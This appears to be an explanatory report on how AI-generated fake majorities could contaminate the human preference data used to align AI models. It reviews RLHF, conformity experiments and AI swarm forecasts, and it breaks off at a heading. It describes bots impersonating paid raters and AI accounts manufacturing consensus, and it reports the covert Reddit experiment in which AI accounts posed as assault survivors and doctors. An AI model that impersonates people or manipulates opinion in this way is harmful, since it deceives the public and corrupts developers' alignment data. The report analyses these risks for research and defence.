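# Synthetic public opinion as a contaminant of human preference data for AI alignment

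## How public opinion enters the training of AI models

Preference data are the human judgments that developers use to shape how an AI model behaves. They include choices between two answers, ratings, survey responses and the conclusions of public deliberations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need these judgments because text from the internet does not settle how a chatbot should answer rude, dangerous or political questions.

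Synthetic public opinion consists of AI-generated posts, comments, votes or survey answers that pass for the views of many independent people. It is a newer form of astroturfing, the practice of disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public support or opposition. It can contaminate preference data when software answers in place of a person, or when a fake majority changes what real people think before a developer asks them.

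### From a comparison to a behaviour

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next word. The resulting model can write fluently but often gives unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) as a three-stage pipeline.

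People first write good answers to sample questions, and developers train the model to imitate them. Writing answers is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness no single answer is correct. So developers then give people the easier job of reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

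Developers use many such choices to train a reward model. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score for an answer. They then adjust the model until the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A standard formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would choose one answer over the other, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

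Human raters take no part in the last stage. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, because otherwise it may start to produce answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

The reward model is meant to score answers that no rater has seen, so a slant in the raters' choices on one question could spread to similar questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a comparison does not record why a person chose an answer, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they were expressing a personal taste or a view of the public good.

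Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Others let an AI model do some of the judging, often against a list of written principles. Human opinion still enters through whoever wrote the principles.

### Who answers, and what the answer changes

People's judgments reach developers in four main forms.

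| Input | Who answers | How they come to answer | What the answer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid ratings | Contract workers | A data company hires them | The comparisons behind the reward model |
| User feedback | Anyone who uses the product | They press a button or leave a comment | The conversations that enter training |
| Opinion surveys | A sample of the public | A survey firm or the developer invites them | The developer's written rules, or its view of where the rules and the public part ways |
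| Deliberative input | A group that reads, discusses or votes on one another's statements | Organisers invite them, sometimes by lottery | Written rules that training then follows |

Paid rating is the best documented of these in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the text and images. Google (2026) includes "human-preference data" in its summary for Gemini, and the same phrase appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has no separate entry for preference ratings. It does mention data that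 OpenAI's vendors and experienced professionals create, which may or may not include ratings.

Ordinary users also contribute, in a less structured way. Anthropic may train on a conversation if the user presses a thumbs or feedback button, or has otherwise agreed. OpenAI may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Neither company explains in its summary whether a thumbs-up serves as a preference label or only as permission to use the chat. This matters for contamination because a preference label would let anyone with an account influence how the model is trained to behave.

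Surveys can influence the documents that set out how models should behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour, and credits users' preferences and public feedback with part of the Spec's evolution since 2024 (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and made some changes where they did not. In *CoVal*, a newer OpenAI prototype that combines features of a survey and a rating task, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had a crowd rank answers to contested prompts. They paired the prompts with written rubrics of the values behind the rankings, so that others can inspect why the crowd liked an answer.

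There is less evidence that public deliberation enters training. In later training, Anthropic aims to teach its model the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, so a public process that rewrote the document could in principle change the model. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one step towards public participation in this kind of training, and it included only US citizens.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish the training summaries, but many lack detail. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 summaries, criticises many as vague or incomplete and lists another 46 models for which the reviewers found none. Neither Anthropic's summary nor OpenAI's says how many raters the company uses, where they live, or how much their choices count relative to the rest of training. It is safe to conclude that human preferences still go into leading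 models, but how much a model's behaviour depends on them is not public.

### PRISM and the ratings people give on contested subjects

Since companies keep their ratings private, outside researchers rely on public datasets. PRISM is useful because its makers sought out disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants were born in 75 countries and included samples meant to mirror the census in Britain and the United States. They earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

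Each participant filled in a survey, including a few sentences on how an AI model should behave, and then had about six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two were meant to be about something that mattered to the participant's values, and two about something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Many of the 8,011 conversations are about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

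The top-rated model depended on who was rating and on the subject. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the US, while Mistral 7B gained seven in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in the controversial conversations and poorly in the unguided ones. In the US sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time. A developer that picks a model by its ratings can therefore get a different winner from different raters, and tampering with raters' opinions could also change the result. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants lean white, Western and educated, and that people who rate for pay may not represent anyone else.

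Two groups of researchers returned to PRISM in 2026. One of them, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, coded the values in its 1,500 written instructions. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and nothing else reached a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted every side's claims laid out so that they could decide, some wanted the consensus of experts, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. About 11% of participants mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a model will discuss; 65% of those were in favour and 23% against. And 18% of all participants objected to a model that is biased or tries to influence its users. These figures are rough because two human coders agreed only moderately on how to sort the answers. The answers were also short, about 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read them as top-of-mind views that probably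 reflect what people had recently seen in the media. If so, fake majorities in the media could influence alignment data through answers like these.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, about a fifth, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant rated a model's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54.

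Ghafouri and colleagues explain the two cases differently. A greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so their scores are close to random. The answer about Kanye West can look balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which impression is stronger at the time. They draw on an older finding in political science that people hold a mix of considerations on a political topic and answer from whichever ones are salient when asked. When they sorted 44 exact repeats with large gaps, they attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference and 14 to a preference built on the spot, with the value-laden cases mostly in the latter group. The sample is small and each classification was a judgment call, but the result fits the wider research that Kanwal and Tran (2026) review in *Constructive Alignment* on how people form preferences through interaction and social influence, and how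 merely asking can alter the answer.

Errors in preference data can lean in one direction, so they do not always average out over many raters. In PluriHarms, a second dataset in which people scored how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. These results do not prove that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would produce a better reward model.

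### Two routes from a fake majority to a training label

An organised campaign could exploit judgments that are unstable and driven by salience. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a campaign might work. A single operator runs many AI accounts that keep stable identities, vary their tone, respond to real people and like one another's posts. The aim is to create a "synthetic consensus" that changes perceived consensus, which is what a person believes most others think. That belief can be far from what others actually think.

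In a hypothetical case, a city is debating a rent cap, and an AI developer wants to know how its model should discuss the subject. The developer shows raters two answers to the question "Should the city cap rents?" Answer A gives the main arguments on each side and does not choose. Answer B treats the cap as the sensible mainstream position and addresses the objections in a closing sentence. Someone who favours the cap controls a few hundred AI-run accounts.

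On the **impersonation route**, software answers in place of a person. It uses one of the operator's accounts, registered as a worker on the rating platform. The software reads both answers, picks B and types a plausible reason, so the developer pays for a judgment that no person holds.

On the **influence route**, a real person answers sincerely after a fake majority has changed their view. This rater rents a flat and had no firm opinion on the rent cap. Over a month, she reads a hundred comments supporting it under local news stories, all written by the operator's software. They have different names and different spelling mistakes, and one is supposedly from a landlord who supports the cap against his own interest. She may conclude that so many people probably know something (informational influence), or she may not want to be the odd one out (normative influence). Either way, when she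 compares the two answers, she picks Answer B because it looks fair to her, while Answer A looks evasive for treating a question that now seems settled to her as open.

The developer now has two identical rows of data, each containing the question, the two answers and a preference for B. In the second case, the operator may never have thought about AI training. A campaign that targets voters will also reach raters, because raters read the news.

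The bot leaves traces, such as an account, a device, a payment address and habits of timing and style, and a developer can demand identification. Such checks may or may not work well against current AI, but if the developer does find the bot, deleting its answers repairs the data. These checks would not flag the renter, because she is who she claims to be, read both answers carefully and means what she says. She would pass an attention check, and probably also the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. Those tests look for people who contradict themselves, and a person whose mind has settled after a month of comments may give the same answer every time. To detect the comments' influence, the developer would need to know what she read before she logged on or what she would have chosen otherwise. It has no record of the first, and nobody has evidence of the second.

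Human raters who change their answers also distort the result more than the same number of added bots. Suppose 1,000 honest raters would split evenly between A and B. If 50 bots join them and pick B, its share rises to 52.4%. If 50 of the human raters switch from A to B instead, its share rises to 55%, because each switch also removes a vote from A. If the developer recruits 10,000 people, the same 50 bots raise B's share to only 50.2%. But if the comments have reached the public at large, one in twenty of the new recruits will also have switched, and B's share stays at 55%. The margin of error is narrower, but the estimate is still wrong. An error that pushes many respondents the same way is called a common shift, and a larger sample does not remove it.

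People often change their minds because of other people, and it is debatable whether a sincere change should count as contamination. The argument for counting it is that the majority that influenced them was fake.

Fake opinion can also directly contaminate the text a model learns from, without first influencing anyone's judgment. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that web crawlers will collect them for AI training. A developer would look for it in different places than contamination of preference data.

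### Which links researchers have measured

No known study follows a fake majority through human raters and preference data into a trained model and back to the public. The existing evidence covers separate steps of this process and is stronger for some than for others.

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms from AI swarms as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) similarly says that components such as memory, adaptive planning and consistent personas are emerging, but that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". The reach of fake opinion is also uncertain. When Russia's Internet Research Agency, which relied on human operators, ran its Twitter campaign in 2016, one percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. How much synthetic opinion paid raters encounter is unknown.

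Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how a visible majority shifts individual judgments, though mostly on tasks unlike rating chatbot answers. Analyses of PRISM have found that raters are unstable on value-laden items and that different crowds favour different models. It is reasonable to infer from these two bodies of work that a fake majority would push raters' scores towards its own position, but nobody can yet say how large the effect would be when people rate chatbot answers.

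Kirk and colleagues compared existing models rather than training new ones on ratings from different crowds, so their rankings cannot show how much a shift among raters would change a reward model. Researchers have studied that step by deliberately changing training labels, which measures the effect of a given distortion but not how often distortions of that size occur. For the last step in the chain, the model's influence on its users, Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that conversations with language models can shift deep-seated beliefs, but no fake majority is known to have shaped the models in those experiments.

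The missing experiment would not be hard to run on a small scale. Researchers could show one group of raters a fake majority opinion and another group none, ask both groups to compare answers to the same contested questions, train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons, and see whether the two models score different answers highest.

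## How visible majorities change people's judgments

Nobody has measured how far a fake majority could move raters, so any estimate has to come from studies of other tasks. Many of those studies are useful here because their majorities were also fake. Psychologists coached actors to give wrong answers, and later researchers planted votes or chose which comments people would see.

In other ways, the experiments are a poor match for preference rating. A rater who compares two chatbot answers sits alone at a screen, often judges something that has no right answer, and may have seen the fake majority weeks earlier. Most of the experiments recorded what people said or clicked within minutes of seeing the majority, sometimes in front of the people who formed it. Someone who answers in front of the majority may agree only out of politeness, whereas a change in private belief would carry over into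 a later rating task if it lasted that long.

### Wrong answers spoken aloud

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a test in which groups of seven to nine male college students called out in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The others worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The subject sat near the end, so he heard most of them before his turn. People who compare such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

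About a quarter of the participants never gave in, and a few gave in nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists retell their classic studies, objects that the usual account leaves out that roughly two-thirds of answers stayed independent. That is a fair defence of human judgment, but a developer pools the answers of many raters, and the pool is badly distorted if a third of them have shifted toward the majority.

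Asch also varied the size of the majority. Participants erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities barely raised the error rate, and 15 opponents had no more effect than three. Later researchers have disputed this plateau, and in one of their models influence keeps growing with each extra person, but by ever smaller amounts. Unanimity mattered more than size. A single partner who gave correct answers cut errors to a quarter of their usual level, and even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority reduced them to 9%. If online crowds work the same way, the hundredth fake comment on a thread adds little influence, and one honest person who visibly disagrees removes much of the effect.

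Asch's monograph the following year helps show how much of this was belief. It reported a version in which the majority still spoke aloud but the subject wrote his answers down. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the original rate. However, there were only 14 subjects, and all but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with what the others said, so the answers were not fully private. In the interviews afterwards, some subjects said they had decided that they must be wrong. Others still saw the lines correctly but gave the false answer anyway. One student in this group mentioned that he had once marked Dewey on a student ballot, although he preferred Truman, because he thought most people wanted Dewey.

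All the subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had yielded. A developer therefore can't expect to find influenced raters by asking them if they were influenced.

The basic result has held up, though the effect has shrunk somewhat. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 line experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. It found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries whose culture puts the group before the individual. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus and found an error rate of 33%. In a second group, which received one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate was 25%.

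### Two reasons to follow a majority

Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished informational from normative influence. Informational influence is accepting what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to another person's expectations, where meeting them brings good feelings and failing to meet them brings alienation. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person can say something they don't believe in order to fit in, or accept an opponent's estimate as evidence without wanting to please the opponent.

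Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the desire to fit in from the belief that the majority is right, using 101 students at New York University. They kept Asch's lines, reduced the majority to three, and ran the task twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, which gave each student 24 chances to follow a wrong majority. Students who sat with the actors and answered aloud made an average of 7.08 such errors. Students who sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel made an average of 5.92.

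On these figures, taking away the faces and voices removed only about a sixth of the errors, whereas Asch's switch to written answers removed two-thirds. The two results are hard to reconcile, and each rests on only 13 or 14 people per condition. Deutsch and Gerard also admit that many of their students didn't realise their answers were anonymous. It seems safe to say that privacy weakens a majority's influence without ending it, but the size of the reduction, which matters most for raters who work alone, is uncertain.

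A common goal had a much larger effect. Deutsch and Gerard told some of the students behind partitions that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students followed the wrong majority an average of 12.47 times, more than twice as often as students who weren't offered the prize, although each error hurt their group's chances. Seven of the 15 said, unprompted, that they felt obligated to the others. A data company that rewards raters as a team might accidentally create a similar pressure.

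Uncertainty also made students easier to influence. Those who began with the memory task averaged 5.71 errors over the two series, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Students who wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's averaged only 1.37. This matters for how developers should collect ratings, but writing an answer first protects only people who formed a judgment before exposure. The renter in the rent-cap example would have had no firm opinion to write down before she read the comments.

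### Questions without a right answer

Evidence on political questions is more relevant to preference data on contested topics than the line task is, because those preferences can't be checked the way the length of a line can. After the line task, Franzen and Mader asked the same people in Bern five yes-or-no questions, such as whether trade unions in Switzerland should have more power. The actors again answered first. For some participants they answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the other four, and for the rest they did the reverse.

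When the actors favoured more power for trade unions, 72% of subjects also favoured it, compared with 29% when the actors opposed it. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

That number is the difference between the answers of subjects who heard opposite majorities. Franzen and Mader had no group that answered without hearing anyone. If both majorities had equally strong effects, each moved answers by about 19 points, but the experiment can't confirm that. The subjects also answered aloud in front of the actors, so some may have hidden their own views. Franzen and Mader note that the questions were mild and general, and that the students may rarely have thought about them.

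Franzen and Mader describe an older experiment that did include people who judged alone. In 1955, they report, Richard Crutchfield asked people whether a society may properly suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of 40 people who judged alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of 50 people who saw a fake majority agree. The answers were anonymous, which makes the difference of almost 40 points more striking. But the sample was small, and Americans in 1955 may have been unusually ready to conform.

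Discussion can also change people's opinions. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) studied 58 people's opinions on a local political issue. After a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only received written information contradicting it. Discussion involves arguments as well as social pressure, so the difference can't be attributed to the majority alone. Mallinson and Hatemi also cite an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they met a group that unanimously opposed them, one of the few signs that such effects can outlast the encounter.

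Raters work for pay, but paying people does not always make their judgments more independent. It did in Bern, where the task was fairly easy. In earlier work that Franzen and Mader review, Baron and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy halved conformity on easy questions and raised it on hard ones. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 online workers the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and the workers chose that answer more often when they were paid for correct answers. This makes sense because people who want to be right but can't tell which answer is correct will use the crowd as evidence. A contested preference question is closer to the hard case, and it has no correct answer to reward. Higher pay therefore looks like weak protection against conformity, though none of these researchers tested it on preference ratings.

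### Counts, votes and repeated sources

Online, people seldom hear a majority speak. They see a number next to an item, or the same claim in several places.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were placed in one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song. When the counts were visible, popular songs became more popular, and the most popular songs differed from world to world. One song that ranked 26th among participants who saw no counts came first in one world and 40th in another.

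Participants chose songs in private, and no choice was right or wrong, but their choices didn't measure belief or lasting taste. The eight worlds also clearly illustrate a common shift, because everyone in a world saw the same counts and was swayed by the same early accidents. Quality limited this effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. When Salganik and Watts later swapped the counts so that unpopular songs looked popular (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008), most of the false rankings became partly true, but the very best songs recovered.

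Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, found that a single fake up-vote raised a comment's final score. Over five months, they randomly gave an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote to each of 101,281 new comments on a news site where users vote comments up or down. The first person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it too, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. A planted down-vote drew some extra down-votes, but other users corrected it with up-votes, and the final score ended up about the same. The herding was clear for comments on politics, on culture and society, and on business, but the researchers could not detect it for several other topics.

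A vote is weak evidence of what a user believes. Users may vote for a comment because it already looks popular, and Muchnik and colleagues did not ask them what they thought. But some developers collect votes as user feedback, and their data includes these votes whether or not they reflect belief.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density or the number of murders in a year, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's estimates. Students who saw the others' estimates gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole did not get significantly closer to the truth.

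Developers often treat agreement among raters as a sign that preference data is good. In Zurich the agreement came from seeing the same numbers. Raters who had all read the same fake comments would also agree more, which would make their data look better.

People are also poor at noticing when many voices come from one source. For *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had people read short news articles on topics such as the future of Japan's economy. Several articles reached the same conclusion, relying either on different primary sources or on a single one. Readers were equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, even right after they had said that independent sources were more believable. They made these judgments privately, about forecasts that nobody could yet check. Later experiments by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion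 of Consensus* (2022), suggest that readers do give extra weight to independent sources when the independence is obvious. An operator with several hundred accounts tries to hide the common source, so readers would not get even the clues that Yousif and colleagues provided.

### Real comments under a Facebook post

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) is the largest and newest of the studies, and the closest to a paid rater's situation. It reports two experiments on how comments affect readers. The two need to be kept apart because the one with a million people measured clicks, while the one that measured attitudes had fewer than 4,000.

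Both used posts in support of Color of Change, a racial justice organisation in the United States. Donati and Song first advertised such posts to about 135,000 Facebook users and collected some 1,500 direct comments. The commenters were not representative of the people who saw the posts. Even in areas where Republicans won less than 30% of the vote, 55% of the comments were conservative, and in strongly Republican areas about 75% were. In the average post, fewer than one comment in five gave a reason for its position. Even without fake accounts, then, a comment section can suggest a majority that doesn't exist. People wrote all the comments, so the study offers no direct evidence on AI-written text.

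In their first experiment, in March and April 2025, Donati and Song showed a post about environmental justice to 1,054,015 Facebook users who had not seen it before. Facebook's testing tool randomly assigned users to see the post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Software immediately hid every new comment so that users could not influence each other, and Donati and Song balanced the visible counts of shares and reactions.

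Comments of any kind raised the share of users who clicked to expand the post from 0.25% to about 0.30%. Facebook shows the text of comments on an advertisement only after that click, so their stance could not have affected it, and the three conditions gave almost identical results. Once people could read the comments, opposing ones raised reactions, comments and shares by 43%, and clicks on the link to the organisation's website by 15%. Supportive comments had no significant effect on either.

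These percentages start from a very low base. The share of users who reacted, commented or shared rose from 0.020% to 0.029%, or roughly 77 people instead of 53 in groups of about 264,000. Most of the million users never opened the comments, so the experiment was smaller than that total suggests. The difference between opposing and supportive comments did hold up under stricter statistical tests.

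It also does not show what anyone believed. Most of the extra activity under opposing comments came from people who supported the post, perhaps because the criticism moved them to defend it. Users of the news site similarly corrected planted down-votes. Someone who saw only the platform's figures might conclude that hostile comments help a cause.

The second experiment suggests the opposite. Donati and Song recruited American adults through Prolific, which also supplied PRISM's participants, and kept 3,868 who passed an attention check and finished the survey. Each person viewed three posts, on the environment, policing and education. One group saw no comments, one saw two supportive comments under each post, and one saw two opposing comments under each. Participants then answered questions about the organisation and the issues, and decided whether to give the organisation part of any winnings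 from a $100 lottery.

Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation's position by 0.118 standard deviations (standard error 0.036, 95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.19). A shift of that size would move a person in the middle of the group that saw no comments to about the 45th percentile of that group. Supportive comments also moved attitudes away from the organisation's position, by 0.032 standard deviations, but this shift was not statistically significant. The difference between the effects of the two kinds of comment was significant, so the stance of the comments did matter for attitudes.

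The result for donations is less clear. Without comments, 73.3% of people pledged some money. Opposing comments lowered this by 5.3 points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 9 points. Supportive comments lowered it too, by 2.8 points, but neither that drop nor the difference between the two comment conditions was statistically significant. Some of the fall may therefore come from having any comments on the page. Neither kind of comment affected sign-ups to the organisation's newsletter.

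It is uncertain why attitudes moved. To measure perceived consensus directly, Donati and Song paid people to guess accurately how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement about race. Democrats who had read opposing comments guessed that progressive views were less common. The change was smaller and insignificant among Republicans, and there was none among independents, yet the effects on attitudes were broadly similar across parties. A change in perceived consensus therefore can't be the whole explanation. Readers may also have found the comments persuasive, or taken them as a sign that the organisation was not respectable.

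This survey is well suited to estimating how a fake majority could affect raters. The participants came from a pool that supplies real preference data, had passed an attention check, and answered alone, and the questions had no right answer. Six short comments from strangers produced a measurable change. However, people answered within minutes of reading the comments, and nobody contacted them later to see whether the change had lasted. Donati and Song studied a single organisation and a single cause. All their posts were progressive, so they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of conservative comments as such.

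Supportive comments had little effect in either experiment, so an operator may gain little by adding them to a post that already takes the operator's side. Their effect is less clear under a neutral news story, like those in the rent-cap example, where every comment adds something the story didn't contain. Muchnik and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which approval spread and disapproval was corrected, but they measured votes. Opposing comments also drew defenders on Facebook, while they lowered support in the survey. These results don't justify treating either asymmetry as a general law of how crowds behave.

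Asch's finding that a single dissenter reduces conformity may have a parallel on Facebook, where an opposing comment shown next to a supportive one did not significantly raise interactions or link clicks. Donati and Song left this pairing out of the survey, so they could not test whether a supportive comment also keeps an opposing one from changing people's attitudes.

### Effect sizes from human crowds

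The table below gives results for estimating how susceptible raters are. It leaves out the studies of songs, factual estimates and repeated sources, which show how crowds go wrong but don't give a simple shift per person. The experiments with spoken answers are best read as upper bounds for a rater who works alone. The attitude result from Donati and Song is the best starting point, though it could be too high for a rater who read the comments a month ago or too low for one who has read a hundred. None of the results in the table measures a lasting attitude.

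| Study | What people saw | Kind of answer | Right answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asch | Unanimous wrong majority in the room | Public, spoken | Yes | Errors rose from under 1% to 36.8% |
| Asch, written version | The same | Partly private | Yes | 12.5% errors |
| Deutsch and Gerard | Three false answers shown as lights | Mostly private | Yes | 5.92 errors in 24 chances, about 25% |
| Franzen and Mader, lines | Five actors in the room | Public, spoken | Yes | 33% errors, or 25% with pay for accuracy |
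| Franzen and Mader, politics | Five actors in the room | Public, spoken | No | 38-point gap between opposite majorities |
| Crutchfield, as Franzen and Mader report | Fake majority | Anonymous | No | Agreement of 58%, against 19% alone |
| Muchnik and colleagues | One planted up-vote | Vote on a website | No | Next viewer 32% more likely to vote up; final score 25% higher |
| Muchnik and colleagues | One planted down-vote | Vote on a website | No | No lasting change in score |
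| Donati and Song, attitudes | Six opposing comments | Private, same session | No | Shift of 0.118 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Donati and Song, donations | Six opposing comments | Private, with money at stake | No | Down 5.3 points from 73.3% (2 to 9 points) |

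## Crowds made of AI accounts and how strongly they influence people

The experiments on majorities used people to form the majority, whether actors, students or Facebook commenters. AI accounts can do this far more cheaply, but they distort preference data only if they reach the people who later rate answers and change what those people think. Real campaigns offer some evidence about reach. The evidence about influence comes mainly from small experiments whose participants knew or suspected that they were dealing with software, a fact that an astroturfing campaign would try to hide.

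### Forecasts and simulations

Schroeder and colleagues' policy paper consists mostly of forecasts. They expect AI swarms to enter communities with tailored appeals, keep whichever messages work best, and stay active for long periods. They predict that such a swarm could create the illusion of majority agreement within days. They point out that a reader who mistakes a thousand coordinated accounts for a thousand independent citizens will give their agreement too much weight.

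Schroeder and colleagues report more limited activity so far. Deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people or events, circulated in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and invented news outlets promote positions on climate policy and foreign aid, but neither is a fake majority. The researchers also concede that field experiments on online manipulation have found modest changes in attitudes, if any.

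Researchers at the University of Southern California have since tested the coordination part of the forecast in a simulation, which Ballon (2026) describes in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*. They built an imitation of the social network X and filled it with 50 AI agents. Ten were told to promote a fictitious candidate, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In the simplest version, the ten campaigners had only that goal. In the second they also had a list of their teammates, and in the third they held strategy sessions and voted on a plan. Having the list was enough to make them repeat one another's points and amplify one another's posts almost as much as holding strategy sessions did. A larger run with 500 agents gave consistent results. The simulation is good evidence that AI agents can produce a fake crowd with little human direction, but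 it had no human audience, so it didn't test whether people would believe the crowd.

Nobody has a good count of how much synthetic opinion is already online. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), a study of an app in which AI characters surround each user, cites an estimate by Ng and Carley that bots generate roughly 20% of social media conversation about global events, but this includes bots of every kind, even useful ones. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that bots now account for most internet traffic, but traffic includes programs that only read pages. We can't tell from either figure how often a rater encounters a fake majority online.

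### Covert comments on Reddit

The best-known field test of covert AI persuasion seriously breached research ethics. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changed or seriously challenged their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas.

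Some comments came from a generic AI model, some from a model that imitated the forum's style, and some were personalised using guesses about the target's age, gender and politics based on their posting history. The researchers reported a success rate of 18% for personalised comments and 17% for generic ones, so personalisation appears to have added almost nothing. The rate for ordinary users was about 3%.

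The rates are hard to interpret. If 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, fewer than 8% succeeded, so the higher rates must be based on a different count. The comparison with humans is also weak. Ordinary users choose which threads to join and how much effort to spend, and The Decoder describes no control group in which human writers answered randomly chosen threads. Part of the gap could come from the choice of threads or from persistence. People who post on this forum have also asked to hear the other side, and some may award a delta out of politeness. Most importantly for preference data, the experiment tested the arguments of individual accounts, not the influence of a fake majority.

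The forum's users had not agreed to take part. One account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and others posed as doctors, lawyers, veterans or members of ethnic minorities. The instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The forum bans undisclosed bots, and the researchers contacted its moderators only after collecting the data. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics committee judged the risks minimal but gave the project lead a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

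The forum's users reportedly did not notice the AI accounts, even though they were reading closely enough to argue back. This result matters here despite the poor controls, because a rater who skims comments under a news story would probably notice less.

### Invented polls

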